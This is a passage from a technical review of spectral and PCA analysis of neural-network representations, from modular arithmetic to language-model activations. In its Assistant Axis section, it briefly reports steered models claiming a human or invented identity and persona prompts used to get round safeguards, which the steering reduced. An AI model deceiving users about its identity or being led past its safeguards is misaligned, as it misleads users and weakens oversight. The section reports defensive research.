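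Δw ≈ ηa[s'(0)û + s''(0)Ĉw], with û = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢzᵢ and Ĉ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ.

The first term pushes every unit along the same direction, as in the large-step theory. The second multiplies w by Ĉ at every step, so the component of w along each eigenvector of Ĉ grows or shrinks exponentially, depending on the signs of the eigenvalue and the readout weight. Because readout weights have both signs, the components along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are large in absolute value grow in some units.

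Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, derive this approximation for networks trained one layer at a time, with each later layer starting from much smaller weights. The approximation holds for a short time at the start of each layer's training. They turn it into a procedure that uses no gradient descent on the hidden layers. At each layer, the procedure keeps the leading eigenvectors of Ĉ, projects the activations onto them and applies a random nonlinear layer.

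Ĉ resembles a covariance matrix, but each term is multiplied by a label, which may be negative. Suppose that a layer receives two independent Gaussian variables, z₁ with variance 9 and z₂ with variance 1, and that the label is z₂² − 1. The covariance has eigenvalues 9 and 1, so its first mode is z₁. With unlimited data, Ĉ has eigenvalue 0 for z₁ and 2 for z₂, so training selects z₂.

Directions with higher variance still have an advantage. If the label also contains b(z₁²/9 − 1), the eigenvalue for z₁ becomes 18b, and z₁ comes first when b exceeds 1/9. Dandi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how well a feature predicts the label and how simple it is for the current representation, where simple means that a weight vector with a small norm can produce it.

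The next layer receives only the selected directions, so they affect its covariance. But the procedure weights them all equally, so their order in that covariance still largely reflects their variance. A trained layer's leading modes can therefore span the features that predict the label without ranking them by how well they predict it.

The theory also predicts how many training examples a feature needs before it can emerge. Let φ be the feature's value on an input and ρ the absolute value of E[yφ²], its correlation with the label in the population. Among all the candidate features, some will correlate with the labels by chance. The feature stands out once ρ is well above the largest chance correlation, which Dandi and colleagues bound by about r√(D/n). Here r is the scale at which chance correlations are largest, and D is the number of directions still available at that scale (a different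 quantity from the entropy-based effective dimension). The required number of examples is then roughly

n ≈ r²D/ρ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving a feature's correlation with the label quadruples the examples it needs. This resembles the detection threshold for a mode in noise, except that here the examples determine what the network learns.

The resulting scaling has been proved in a model with a known answer. The inputs are Gaussian in d dimensions, about √d hidden variables are quadratic functions of the input, and the label depends on a quadratic function of those hidden variables. The method recovers the hidden variables once the number of examples, n, is large compared with d^2.5, while a fixed kernel needs at least about d⁴ examples to do better than guessing. For d = 100, these scales are 100,000 and 100 million examples. In simulations with d between 80 and 140, the error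 fell near the predicted scale, at about the same n where the leading eigenvalues of Ĉ separated from the bulk.

Dandi and colleagues used real data, classifying CIFAR-10 pictures as animals or vehicles. They computed eigenvectors of Ĉ from n pictures and compared them with eigenvectors computed from all 60,000 pictures in the dataset. The overlaps rose at values of n close to those predicted. Because the overlaps had to approach 1 as n neared 60,000, only the values of n at which they rose test the prediction. The test also concerns the procedure's own eigenvectors, not those of a network trained by gradient descent.

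A second experiment did use gradient descent. It measured how far the eight leading directions of each layer's activations overlapped with the 20 to 80 directions that the procedure kept, in networks with four hidden layers. When the layers were trained one at a time, the overlap rose in steps as each layer was trained. When all layers were trained together, the clean steps disappeared. This supports a link between the label-weighted directions and the leading subspace early in training, but it doesn't show that individual modes match.

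Dandi and colleagues call their method a "surrogate" for deep learning and do not claim it is a competitive way to train networks. They leave the later stages of training as an open problem. Their proof that the selected features converge as layers get wider also requires a spectral gap, this time between the eigenvalues of the label-weighted problem.

### Objectives with known mode functions

Some networks train without labels, and for some of their objectives theory says exactly which functions the best possible representation should contain. In self-supervised learning on images, for example, a network sees altered copies of the same picture, such as crops, and learns to give them similar representations. Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*, start from a kernel defined by the data:

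k(u, u') = P(u, u') / (P(u)P(u')),

where P(u, u') is the probability that u and u' arise as two altered copies of the same input. The kernel is large for pairs that appear together more often than chance. Several common objectives reach their optimum when the network's d outputs span the d leading eigenfunctions of this kernel.

For example, suppose each input consists of two independent bits, b₁ and b₂, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each altered copy flips b₁ with probability 0.05 and b₂ with probability 0.2. The eigenfunctions are then the constant, b₁, b₂ and the product b₁b₂, with eigenvalues 1, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.29. Functions whose values the alterations change less often have larger eigenvalues, regardless of how useful they are for a later task.

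An encoder with three outputs should learn the first three functions, but its units may contain any rotation of them. If the objective makes inner products between representations match the kernel as closely as possible, kernel PCA undoes the rotation, because rotating the units leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. After centring, the modes are b₁ with eigenvalue 0.81 and b₂ with eigenvalue 0.36. If the objective instead forces all outputs to be uncorrelated with equal variance, the covariance eigenvalues are equal, and kernel PCA can recover only the span. To recover the order, one must then measure how well each function in the span agrees between the paired altered copies.

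Varıcı and colleagues prove that one can also build the order into training. Their basic version learns one function at a time and holds the earlier ones fixed. At the optimum it recovers each eigenfunction up to a scaling factor, provided that the base objective recovers the right span at every stage, each new function is orthogonal to the earlier ones, and all the eigenvalues are distinct. If the two bits in the example had the same flip probability, their eigenvalues would be equal, and no method could recover b₁ and b₂ separately from this kernel.

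These guarantees apply to exact optima, which a finite network trained on a finite sample may not reach. Varıcı and colleagues therefore tested their algorithms on synthetic kernels with known eigenfunctions and report that the algorithms recovered them. The true eigenfunctions are unknown for real images, so they tested the algorithms indirectly by using the estimated eigenvalues to decide which features to keep. They found the eigenvalues effective for trading accuracy against representation size.

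## What have the modes shown in language models and networks that learn arithmetic?

Months, weekdays and the numbers on a clock all repeat in a cycle, so researchers can predict from theory what their modes should look like and check a trained network against the prediction. They have no such prediction for most of what a language model represents, and in those cases the modes depend heavily on what the researcher counts as one input.

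### What counts as one data point

In a language model, each data point can be the hidden vector of a single token, the hidden vector of a prompt's last token, or an average of the hidden vectors of thousands of tokens. Each choice gives a different covariance for the same weights.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first varies from token to token with variance 9 and has the same average in every text. The second stays constant within a text and varies between texts with variance 1. If every token is a point, the eigenvalues are 9 and 1, and the first mode distinguishes tokens. If every point is an average over 100 tokens that vary independently, the first unit's variance falls to 0.09 while the second's stays at 1, so the first mode distinguishes texts. In general, averages over m such tokens have covariance

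Σ_between + Σ_within/m,

where Σ_between is the covariance of the texts' true averages and Σ_within is the covariance inside a text. Tokens in real texts depend on one another, so the second term usually shrinks more slowly than this.

Choosing inputs is simpler for a network that adds whole numbers. It stores one learned vector, called an embedding, for each number. For the numbers 0 to 96, these 97 vectors are the entire population, so the choice of inputs adds no sampling error.

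### Circles in networks that add

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by a fixed number p. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind language models) on a fifth of the 9,409 possible pairs for p = 97. It fitted the training pairs within about 500 steps but took 14,360 steps on average to reach 99% accuracy on the remaining pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

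In 2022, Ziming Liu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of networks trained on modular arithmetic on leading principal components and found that the numbers lay on a circle. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer had learned, which explains what the circles are for.

Place each number a at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding p to a number brings it back to the same place, so adding numbers modulo p is the same as adding angles. The network can find the cosine of the combined angle from products of coordinates:

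cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).

It then scores each candidate answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct sum. With p = 97 and a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answers score 0.998. Each frequency has its own circle, and adding the scores from several frequencies widens this margin.

### Why the eigenvalues come in equal pairs

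A circle can appear without any arithmetic. Suppose that the similarity of two months depends only on their distance round the year: 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbours (including December and January), and 0 otherwise. Give month j the value cos(θj), with θ = 2πm/12. Multiplying by the Gram matrix replaces this value with

cos(θj) + ½cos(θ(j − 1)) + ½cos(θ(j + 1)) = (1 + cos θ)cos(θj).

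The wave keeps its shape, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + cos(2πm/12). By the same calculation, sin(θj) is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so waves that repeat one to five times a year come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. Centring removes the constant, m = 0.

| Waves per year | Eigenvalue of each mode | Share of centred variance, both modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 37% |
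| 2 | 1.50 | 30% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 3% |

Plotting the months on the first pair of modes gives a circle. Because the two eigenvalues are equal, the similarities between months determine the plane of the circle but not the direction of each mode within it. The first mode may therefore contrast January with July in one analysis and April with October in another, even when the similarities are the same.

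In practice, a small irregularity determines the axes. If the similarity of December and January rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the first two eigenvalues move about 2% apart, and the first mode now peaks at the turn of the year. A reader would probably call it "winter against summer", although only the similarity of one pair of months changed.

The share of the variance is also a poor measure of how circular a representation is. With seven weekdays and the same rule, the first pair holds 65% instead of 37%, because the variance is split among fewer waves.

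### Waves without a cycle

Cutting the link between December and January puts the months on a line with two ends. The leading centred mode is still one complete wave, sin(2πj/13), although the similarities are no longer periodic. The first two eigenvalues are 1.89 and 1.77, and together they hold 36% of the variance, almost the same share as for the true cycle. On a plot of these two modes, the months form a slightly squashed ring, in which the gap between December and January is only about a quarter longer than the longest step between neighbouring months.

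Smooth similarity is enough to produce such waves. Shinn (2023) warned about them in neuroscience in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) comment that dimensionality reduction optimises particular statistical features, which need not match the most intuitive explanation. Anyone who sees a ring should check in the similarities themselves whether the two ends of the sequence are as close as any other neighbours.

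### Does the spectrum cause generalisation?

Truong and colleagues tracked the covariance of the 128-unit last hidden layer through grokking, computing it every 200 steps from the same 512 training pairs. They summarised it with the normalised spectral entropy, which is the logarithm of the effective dimension divided by the logarithm of the number of units, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Across ten runs, the measure of the spectrum's flatness fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the network reached 99% accuracy on unseen pairs. The effective dimension correspondingly fell from about 44 to 19. Sampling noise cannot explain this, because with 512 inputs and 128 units it would lower the measure for a perfectly flat spectrum only from 1 to about 0.97.

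The claim about timing is weaker. Truong and colleagues write that the entropy crossed a threshold of 0.609 before generalisation in every run. But 0.609 is the average value at the moment of generalisation, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so some generalised while still above the threshold. In a separate set of five runs, three generalised above it. The better evidence is that entropy dropped sharply before generalisation in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. However, this lead is measured to the point where test accuracy reaches 99%, after most of the improvement has happened. On a second task, combining permutations of five objects, the sharp drop came first in only five of ten runs.

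To test for a causal role, they replaced each activation vector in part of the loss with a mixture of 90% of itself and 10% of another input's vector. The networks generalised about 5,000 steps later (p = 0.044, with ten runs in each group). In another 30 runs, they also rescaled the weights to keep their overall size the same as in normal training. Of these, 28 generalised, on average 8,304 steps later than normal.

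Mixing each vector with an unrelated one multiplies the whole covariance by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which leaves every eigenvalue's share unchanged. The mixing, which Truong and colleagues describe as a way to prevent the covariance from collapsing, can therefore affect the entropy only indirectly, by training the network to classify mixed vectors. This harder task could delay generalisation by itself and keep the entropy high as a by-product. The rescaled runs make weight size an unlikely explanation for the whole delay, but they don't separate entropy from the other effects of mixing. Truong and colleagues list altered gradients and changes in the optimiser's internal estimates as possible confounders, and they don't claim to have shown a fully causal relationship.

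Low entropy is not sufficient for a network to generalize to unseen pairs. A multilayer perceptron (a plain network without the transformer's attention mechanism) trained on addition with p = 41 had near-zero accuracy on unseen pairs for 80,000 steps, even though its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, much further than the transformer's.

The content of the modes distinguished the two networks. For each of the transformer's ten leading modes, Truong and colleagues found the cosine or sine wave of a + b that best matched its scores. The average correlation rose from 0.115, about what chance would give for the best of 96 waves, to 0.62 when the network generalised. In the perceptron, the best correlation never exceeded 0.052.

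This measure probably understates how wave-like the transformer's modes are, because it doesn't account for the arbitrary choice of axes within each cosine and sine pair. A mode that lies exactly in the pair's plane but halfway between the cosine and the sine scores only 0.71, and perfect circles would score about 0.90 on average. Measuring how much of each pair lies in the span of the leading modes would avoid the problem.

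The evidence supports the claim that a fall in entropy accompanies generalisation in these transformers, but it is much weaker evidence that the fall causes generalisation.

### Months and weekdays in language models

Language models also arrange months in circles, probably because of the text they learn from. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models, and their predictions matched the representations in large language models.

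The circle of months persisted in embeddings of moderate dimension even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence naming two months, so it does not depend only on months being mentioned together. They explain this with a hidden variable that influences many words at once. For months, the season is a natural candidate, since words such as "snow" and "harvest" also indicate the time of year.

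*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, including that of celestial objects arranged on a sphere. On a sphere with full rotational symmetry, the first three non-constant modes have equal eigenvalues, so kernel PCA can determine only the three-dimensional space they span.

A circle can appear in the modes even if the model does not use it. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) examined 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar prompts for months. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the two leading components of the activations at the day or month formed circles in many layers. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, also had circles, but its accuracy on both tasks was trivial.

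Testing whether the model uses the circle requires changing the activations. For example, a researcher could take the activation for Monday, rotate its component in the circle's plane by two-sevenths of a turn, leave the rest unchanged and run the remaining layers. If the model uses the circle to identify the day, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Friday. The same rotation in a different plane with similar variance should not have this effect.

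Even a successful test at the seven days would not show that the positions between them mean anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined this question using 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. An activation between two days might be a real intermediate position, or the context might have shifted all seven days in the same direction. To separate these possibilities, the study replaced the final word of each excerpt with each weekday in turn and subtracted the mean of the seven activations. It also measured how strongly the readout responds to small changes in the activation, and reports that in three models the response was stronger between the days than at them. This would be expected if the readout sorts activations into seven categories with boundaries between them, and it gives little support to the idea that the model represents the week as a continuous circle.

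### The spectrum through pretraining and post-training

When researchers study a language model's activations as a whole, they usually summarise the spectrum rather than interpret single modes. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed the effective dimension of the last layer at many training checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo-2 models. Their data points were the last tokens of 15,000 web texts, each text at most 512 tokens long.

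The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective dimension dropped sharply at the start, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. The same three phases appeared in intermediate layers, on other datasets and with different numbers of texts. OLMo-2-7B has 4,096 units in this layer, so γ is about 0.27. If all directions had equal variance, sampling noise would lower the measured effective dimension by about 13%, far too little to create these phases.

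Li and colleagues link the expansion to memorising short phrases. Pythia's predictions agreed most closely with the frequencies of word sequences in its training data late in that phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA's factual questions rose mostly during the later contraction, while accuracy on SciQ's multiple-choice science questions improved in both phases. A falling effective dimension is therefore not a general sign of learning, even if it accompanies generalisation in modular addition.

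Across saved stages of Pythia-1B's training, SciQ accuracy and effective dimension had a correlation of −0.76. But successive stages of one run are not independent, and two quantities that both drift during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

The rise and fall also appeared in a small linear model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The contraction occurred only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer feature dimensions than classes. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary has many more tokens than the layer has dimensions. This makes the explanation plausible, although the small model assumes that learning one example never changes the output for another.

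Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, also changed the spectrum. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three stages of post-training. The effective dimension rose when the model learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. They interpret this as a narrower range of solutions. The effective dimension fell alongside this apparent narrowing, but the experiment didn't change one while holding the other fixed, so we can't tell whether one caused the other.

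They also removed the leading directions from the finished models, or kept only those directions, and measured accuracy on SciQ, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | 10 leading removed | 50 leading removed | Only 10 leading kept | Only 50 leading kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

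For this task, the 50 largest modes were neither necessary nor close to sufficient. Li and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the full spectrum, but the test doesn't show this. Keeping 50 of 4,096 directions discards almost all of them, and performance could depend on only a few hundred modes in the middle of the spectrum.

### A leading mode with a name

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) interpreted a single leading mode and then tested the interpretation. They instructed three language models to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and collected 1,200 responses for each role. Another language model judged whether each response was fully or partly in character. For each role, they averaged the activations over all response tokens separately for the fully and partly in-character responses, so a role could supply two data points.

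| Model | Role vectors | Units | Modes needed for 70% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4,608 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 5,120 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 8,192 | 19 |

The first mode holds at least 17.5% of the variance in Gemma, because four modes hold 70%, but in Llama it could hold as little as 3.7%. There are far more units than points, although averaging over so many tokens removes much of the noise in each point. The choice of roles is a greater concern, because the researchers wrote the list with the help of a language model, so it is not a random sample from any defined population of characters. A list with fewer fantastical characters might give a different first mode.

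Roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end of the first mode, and bard and ghost were at the other. The models' default behaviour, which was not among the role vectors, lay close to the evaluator end of this mode but nearer the middle of the next nine. The order of the roles along the first mode was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Repeating the analysis with 240 character traits also gave a first mode running from calm and conscientious to impulsive or hostile, which suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on the list of roles.

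The second and third modes agreed less well. The correlation between Qwen and Llama was 0.89 for the second mode and 0.56 for the third, and Gemma's third mode was nearly unrelated to theirs. The models may differ, or they may share a space within which the modes are rotated because their eigenvalues are close. Comparing the spans of the first three modes would help distinguish these explanations.

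For their interventions, Lu and colleagues used the average activation of the default assistant minus the average role vector, a direction they call the Assistant Axis and compute without PCA. Its cosine with the first mode was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, and they report that it worked as well as the first mode in their interventions. They recommend the Assistant Axis for other models because the first mode is not guaranteed to be an assistant direction there.

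Adding a multiple of the axis to the activations changed the models' behaviour as the name predicts. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human or invented identity, and steering towards it reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get round a model's safeguards. Lu and colleagues then tried a milder intervention, which acts only when the projection of the activation h on the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

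h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

For example, if v has length one, τ is 2 and the projection is −1, the method adds 3v to bring the projection up to 2. It leaves a projection of 5 unchanged. Applied to several layers of Qwen and Llama, the method cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same kinds of evaluation, so the gain could be smaller on new prompts. Still, this is much stronger evidence than the position of roles on a plot, because changing the projection changed the models' behaviour.

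The axis also depends on the language of the prompts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed it for English and 30 other languages in Qwen 3 32B. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The cosine between axes from two independent runs was 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the errors in the runs are independent, dividing 0.378 by √(0.969 × 0.886) corrects for them and gives about 0.41. Sampling noise therefore explains very little of the difference, and an axis estimated from English prompts approximates the Swahili axis poorly.

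## Does a large mode matter to what the network computes?

The weights after a hidden layer determine how much of each mode reaches the output, but the layer's covariance leaves them out. Researchers still often rank modes by eigenvalue and treat the eigenvalue as a measure of importance. In *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces and Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, for example, Marshall (2023) decomposes the kernel of a network's last hidden layer and uses the eigenvalues as importance scores for its features.

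### How much of a mode reaches the output

With a linear readout f(x) = WᵀΦ(x) + b, a mode with direction uₖ and mode function eₖ contributes √λₖ eₖ(x) Wᵀuₖ to the output. The mode functions are uncorrelated and have variance one, so the total variance of the outputs is

Σₖ λₖ‖Wᵀuₖ‖².

The term for mode k is its readout-weighted variance, which is large only if the eigenvalue and the readout weight along the mode are large enough together.

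Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances 9 and 1, and the output equals the second unit's value. The first mode holds 90% of the variance, but its readout-weighted variance is 9 × 0 = 0, so deleting it would not change the output. The second mode has a readout-weighted variance of 1 × 1 = 1.

Sampling error affects this measure too. If both units had variance 4, any two perpendicular directions would be valid modes. The readout-weighted variances would be 0 and 4 along the units' own axes, but 2 and 2 along the diagonals. Only the total of 4 is the same for every choice of modes, so modes with close eigenvalues need a combined value.

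Output variance can also overstate a mode's role in a classifier, which picks the class with the highest output. A mode that raises all the outputs equally has a large readout-weighted variance but never changes the chosen class. Subtracting the average readout weights over the classes from each class's weights removes this effect. At earlier layers, a mode's effect on the output depends on the input, so no single W describes it, and researchers have to measure it by changing the activations.

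### The same function with the modes reversed

Multiplying the second unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But the variances become 9 and 100, so the second unit now has 92% of the variance and becomes the first mode. Its readout-weighted variance is still 1. The same change is possible in a network with ReLU units, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 multiplies its activation by exactly 10.

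Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show how far this freedom goes in a linear network with one hidden layer. If W₁ holds the incoming weights and W₂ the outgoing ones, replacing them with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. Q can stretch and mix the units as well as rotate them. Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all the weights that reach the lowest possible error on a task. In one example, where the network had to place items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the outline of an elephant. The outputs were still correct, but kernel PCA of the hidden layer would show the elephant rather than the hierarchy.

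### What limits the freedom

Weight decay penalises the squared size of the weights, so training with it favours some of these solutions over others. If a unit's incoming weights have length a and its outgoing weights have length b, multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c gives a penalty proportional to c²a² + b²/c², which is smallest when the two rescaled lengths are equal. Weight decay also shrinks the incoming weights of a unit that no output uses, so the unread mode with 90% of the variance would eventually disappear.

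Braun and colleagues prove that all solutions with the smallest total squared weights have the same Gram matrix, and therefore the same modes. The same is true of solutions that minimise the squared activations plus the squared readout weights. For the second group, the output variance along a mode is proportional to the square of its eigenvalue (leaving the mean aside), so modes with larger eigenvalues have a larger effect on the output.

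Even when a network's weights are as small as the task allows, a larger hidden mode can contribute less variance to the output than a smaller one. Suppose two independent inputs have variances 5 and 1, and the network must output the first input unchanged and three times the second. The solution with the smallest weights has hidden variances of 5 and 3, but output variances of 5 and 9. The first input has the larger hidden variance but the smaller output variance because the hidden variances also reflect the variances of the inputs.

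Braun and colleagues also find that a network must use a representation determined by the task to withstand noise in its weights. Noise in the readout weights disturbs the output more when the activations are large, and noise in the incoming weights disturbs it more when the readout weights are large, so a network is fragile when its activations and readout weights are unbalanced. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new inputs don't require such a representation. The proofs cover only linear networks at an exact optimum, but simulations with nonlinear networks followed the same pattern.

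Normalisation also restricts how units can be scaled. Standardising every unit to variance one rules out enlarging a single unit and shrinking its outgoing weight. But in the two-unit example both eigenvalues would then be 1, and neither unit would be the leading mode. Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, fixes the overall size of each activation vector but leaves the relative sizes of the units free. Many normalised layers also multiply each unit by a learned factor afterwards, which makes it possible to rescale individual units again.

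A third option is to constrain the readout. *Physics-Informed Neural Embeddings of PDE Solution Families* (Jimenez, Mayboroda and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to solve partial differential equations, such as the Burgers equation for a simplified viscous fluid. A shared network produces 20 numbers for each point in space and time, and 20 linear readouts combine them into solutions for 20 different initial conditions. Two training runs can reach the same solutions with different representations, H and Ĥ, where H = AĤ for some invertible matrix A. Their covariances then satisfy C = AĈAᵀ, and the eigenvalues are guaranteed to match only if A is orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). Jimenez and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the readout matrix towards being orthogonal, which makes A nearly orthogonal too.

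With this penalty, two to four modes held about 95% of the variance for the Burgers equation, depending on the family of initial conditions. Jimenez and colleagues derive a bound on how much the eigenvalues can differ between runs. The bound shrinks as the runs solve the equation more accurately and the readouts get closer to orthogonal.

An orthogonal readout has ‖Wᵀuₖ‖ = 1 for every mode, so each eigenvalue equals the mode's readout-weighted variance. The eigenvalues are then also those of the covariance of the 20 readout values, which depend only on the solutions and on a fixed formula that imposes the initial and boundary conditions. The spectrum is reproducible because it describes the solutions, and a researcher could compute it from a conventional solver's results without any hidden layer. The penalty makes eigenvalues meaningful in networks trained with it, but this doesn't show whether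 they are meaningful in networks trained without it.

### Easy and hard features

The rescaling argument shows that variance need not match importance, but not that the two differ in ordinary training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, using networks trained on a task the researchers controlled completely. Each network took a list of binary inputs and computed two features of it, each at a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise. The networks computed both features perfectly on held-out inputs, so both mattered equally to the output.

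Lampinen and colleagues measured how strongly the last hidden layer represented a feature by using linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value, then recording the share of variance explained on test inputs. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%.

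A tenfold difference in variance means the activations for the two values of the easy feature are about 3.2 times as far apart as those for the hard feature. If the two outputs vary by similar amounts, the readout weight on the hard feature's direction must be about 3.2 times as large as the weight on the easy feature's. Training produced the same kind of imbalance as the rescaling in the two-unit example.

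Because of this imbalance, anyone who looks only at the leading modes misses the hard feature. The first two modes grouped the inputs by the easy feature alone, and the hard feature appeared in the third. When the networks had to output two, three or four easy features, the hard one moved to the fourth, fifth or sixth mode. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that in a network computing hundreds of features, an important but complex one might not appear at all in a plot of the leading modes.

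They then varied the training order to find out why the easy feature took up more variance than the hard one. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up more.

The way a network computes a hard feature also contributes to the bias. A network can compute whether a sum is odd through several intermediate quantities, such as the sum itself, and its activations may represent these more strongly than the final answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate indicator for each of the 16 patterns that the four relevant inputs can form, since any function of those inputs is a weighted sum of these indicators. A large gap remained when the networks learned both features together. The gap disappeared when they learned the hard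 feature first, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance. Learning order and the variety of intermediate quantities together account for most of the bias.

The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the networks had fully learned it, especially while their accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest. So a growing mode is weak evidence that the network is getting better at the distinction the mode shows.

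Features present in 10% of the inputs took up less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to rare features receiving fewer training updates, but some of the difference follows from the formula for variance. A binary feature present with probability q has variance q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for the common feature and 0.09 for the rare one. Even if both features moved the activations by the same distance, the common one would have about 2.8 times the variance.

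The direction of the bias is hard to predict in other networks, so no general correction can convert a mode's variance into importance. Convolutional networks trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape favoured colour, which they learned first. Residual networks, which add each block's input to its output, also learned colour first but favoured shape. Adding distracting objects to the images reversed this preference. Combining the Adam optimiser with moderate dropout (randomly switching off units) gave simple networks a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end of training.

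These networks are small and their tasks are artificial. Lampinen and colleagues describe their findings as broadly consistent with those of Fel and colleagues, who studied a residual network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In that network, simpler features tended to appear earlier and to matter more to its decisions, although complex features also contributed. Variance and importance may therefore be more closely related in realistic networks than in an experiment designed to make the features equally important.

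### Outlier units in language models

In language models, a few units can dominate the covariance. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reported that one to three units often dominated the measured similarity between representations in models such as GPT-2 and BERT, but these were not the units that mattered most to the models' behaviour. If one unit in a layer of 768 has 1,000 times the variance of each of the others and is uncorrelated with them, it holds 57% of the total variance and forms the first mode by itself.

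Standardising the units before the analysis prevents this, and Timkey and van Schijndel recommended it for similarity measures. But standardising also changes the kernel, so the eigenvalues no longer describe how quickly a readout would learn from the original activations.

Later work shows that a model's predictions can also depend on extreme activations being large, but hardly on how they vary. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that setting a handful of these activations to zero ruined a model's predictions, while fixing them at their usual values had almost no effect.

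Llama-3.1-8B probably depends on its first mode, even though that mode is uninformative about the differences between texts. The mode came mostly from the first position of each text, where the representation has extreme values. Deleting the mode would replace those values with an average over all positions, which is much smaller, and this would probably damage the computation severely.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

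Another way to test the leading modes is to keep only them and check whether the network still behaves the same. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) with transformers trained on balanced brackets and on code completion. They simplified the models' internal vectors with dimensionality reduction and clustering, then compared the simplified models with the originals.

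The simplified models matched the originals closely on inputs like those in training, but less closely on inputs that tested whether the models had learned a general rule. Sometimes the original followed the rule on these inputs and the simplified version failed. Other times the simplified version did better, which still makes it a poor description of the original.

This result is not surprising, because a mode's variance depends on the inputs. Suppose a feature shifts the activations by one unit whenever it is present, and it is present in 1% of familiar inputs. Its variance is about 0.01, so an analysis that keeps only the leading modes will probably discard it. On harder inputs where the feature is present half the time, its variance is 0.25, about 25 times as large, but the simplified network cannot represent it. Lampinen and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the features needed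 for harder inputs may be more complex and therefore account for less variance to begin with. In either case, high accuracy with only the leading modes shows that those modes are enough for the inputs tested.

### Modes of learning in the weights

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) makes the stronger claim that standard tools for analysing representations cannot detect some of the structure in what a network learns. Xu trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and decomposed the changes in their weights rather than the activations themselves. For each analysis, Xu took 20 consecutive updates to the attention weights and found the few directions that accounted for most of the change.

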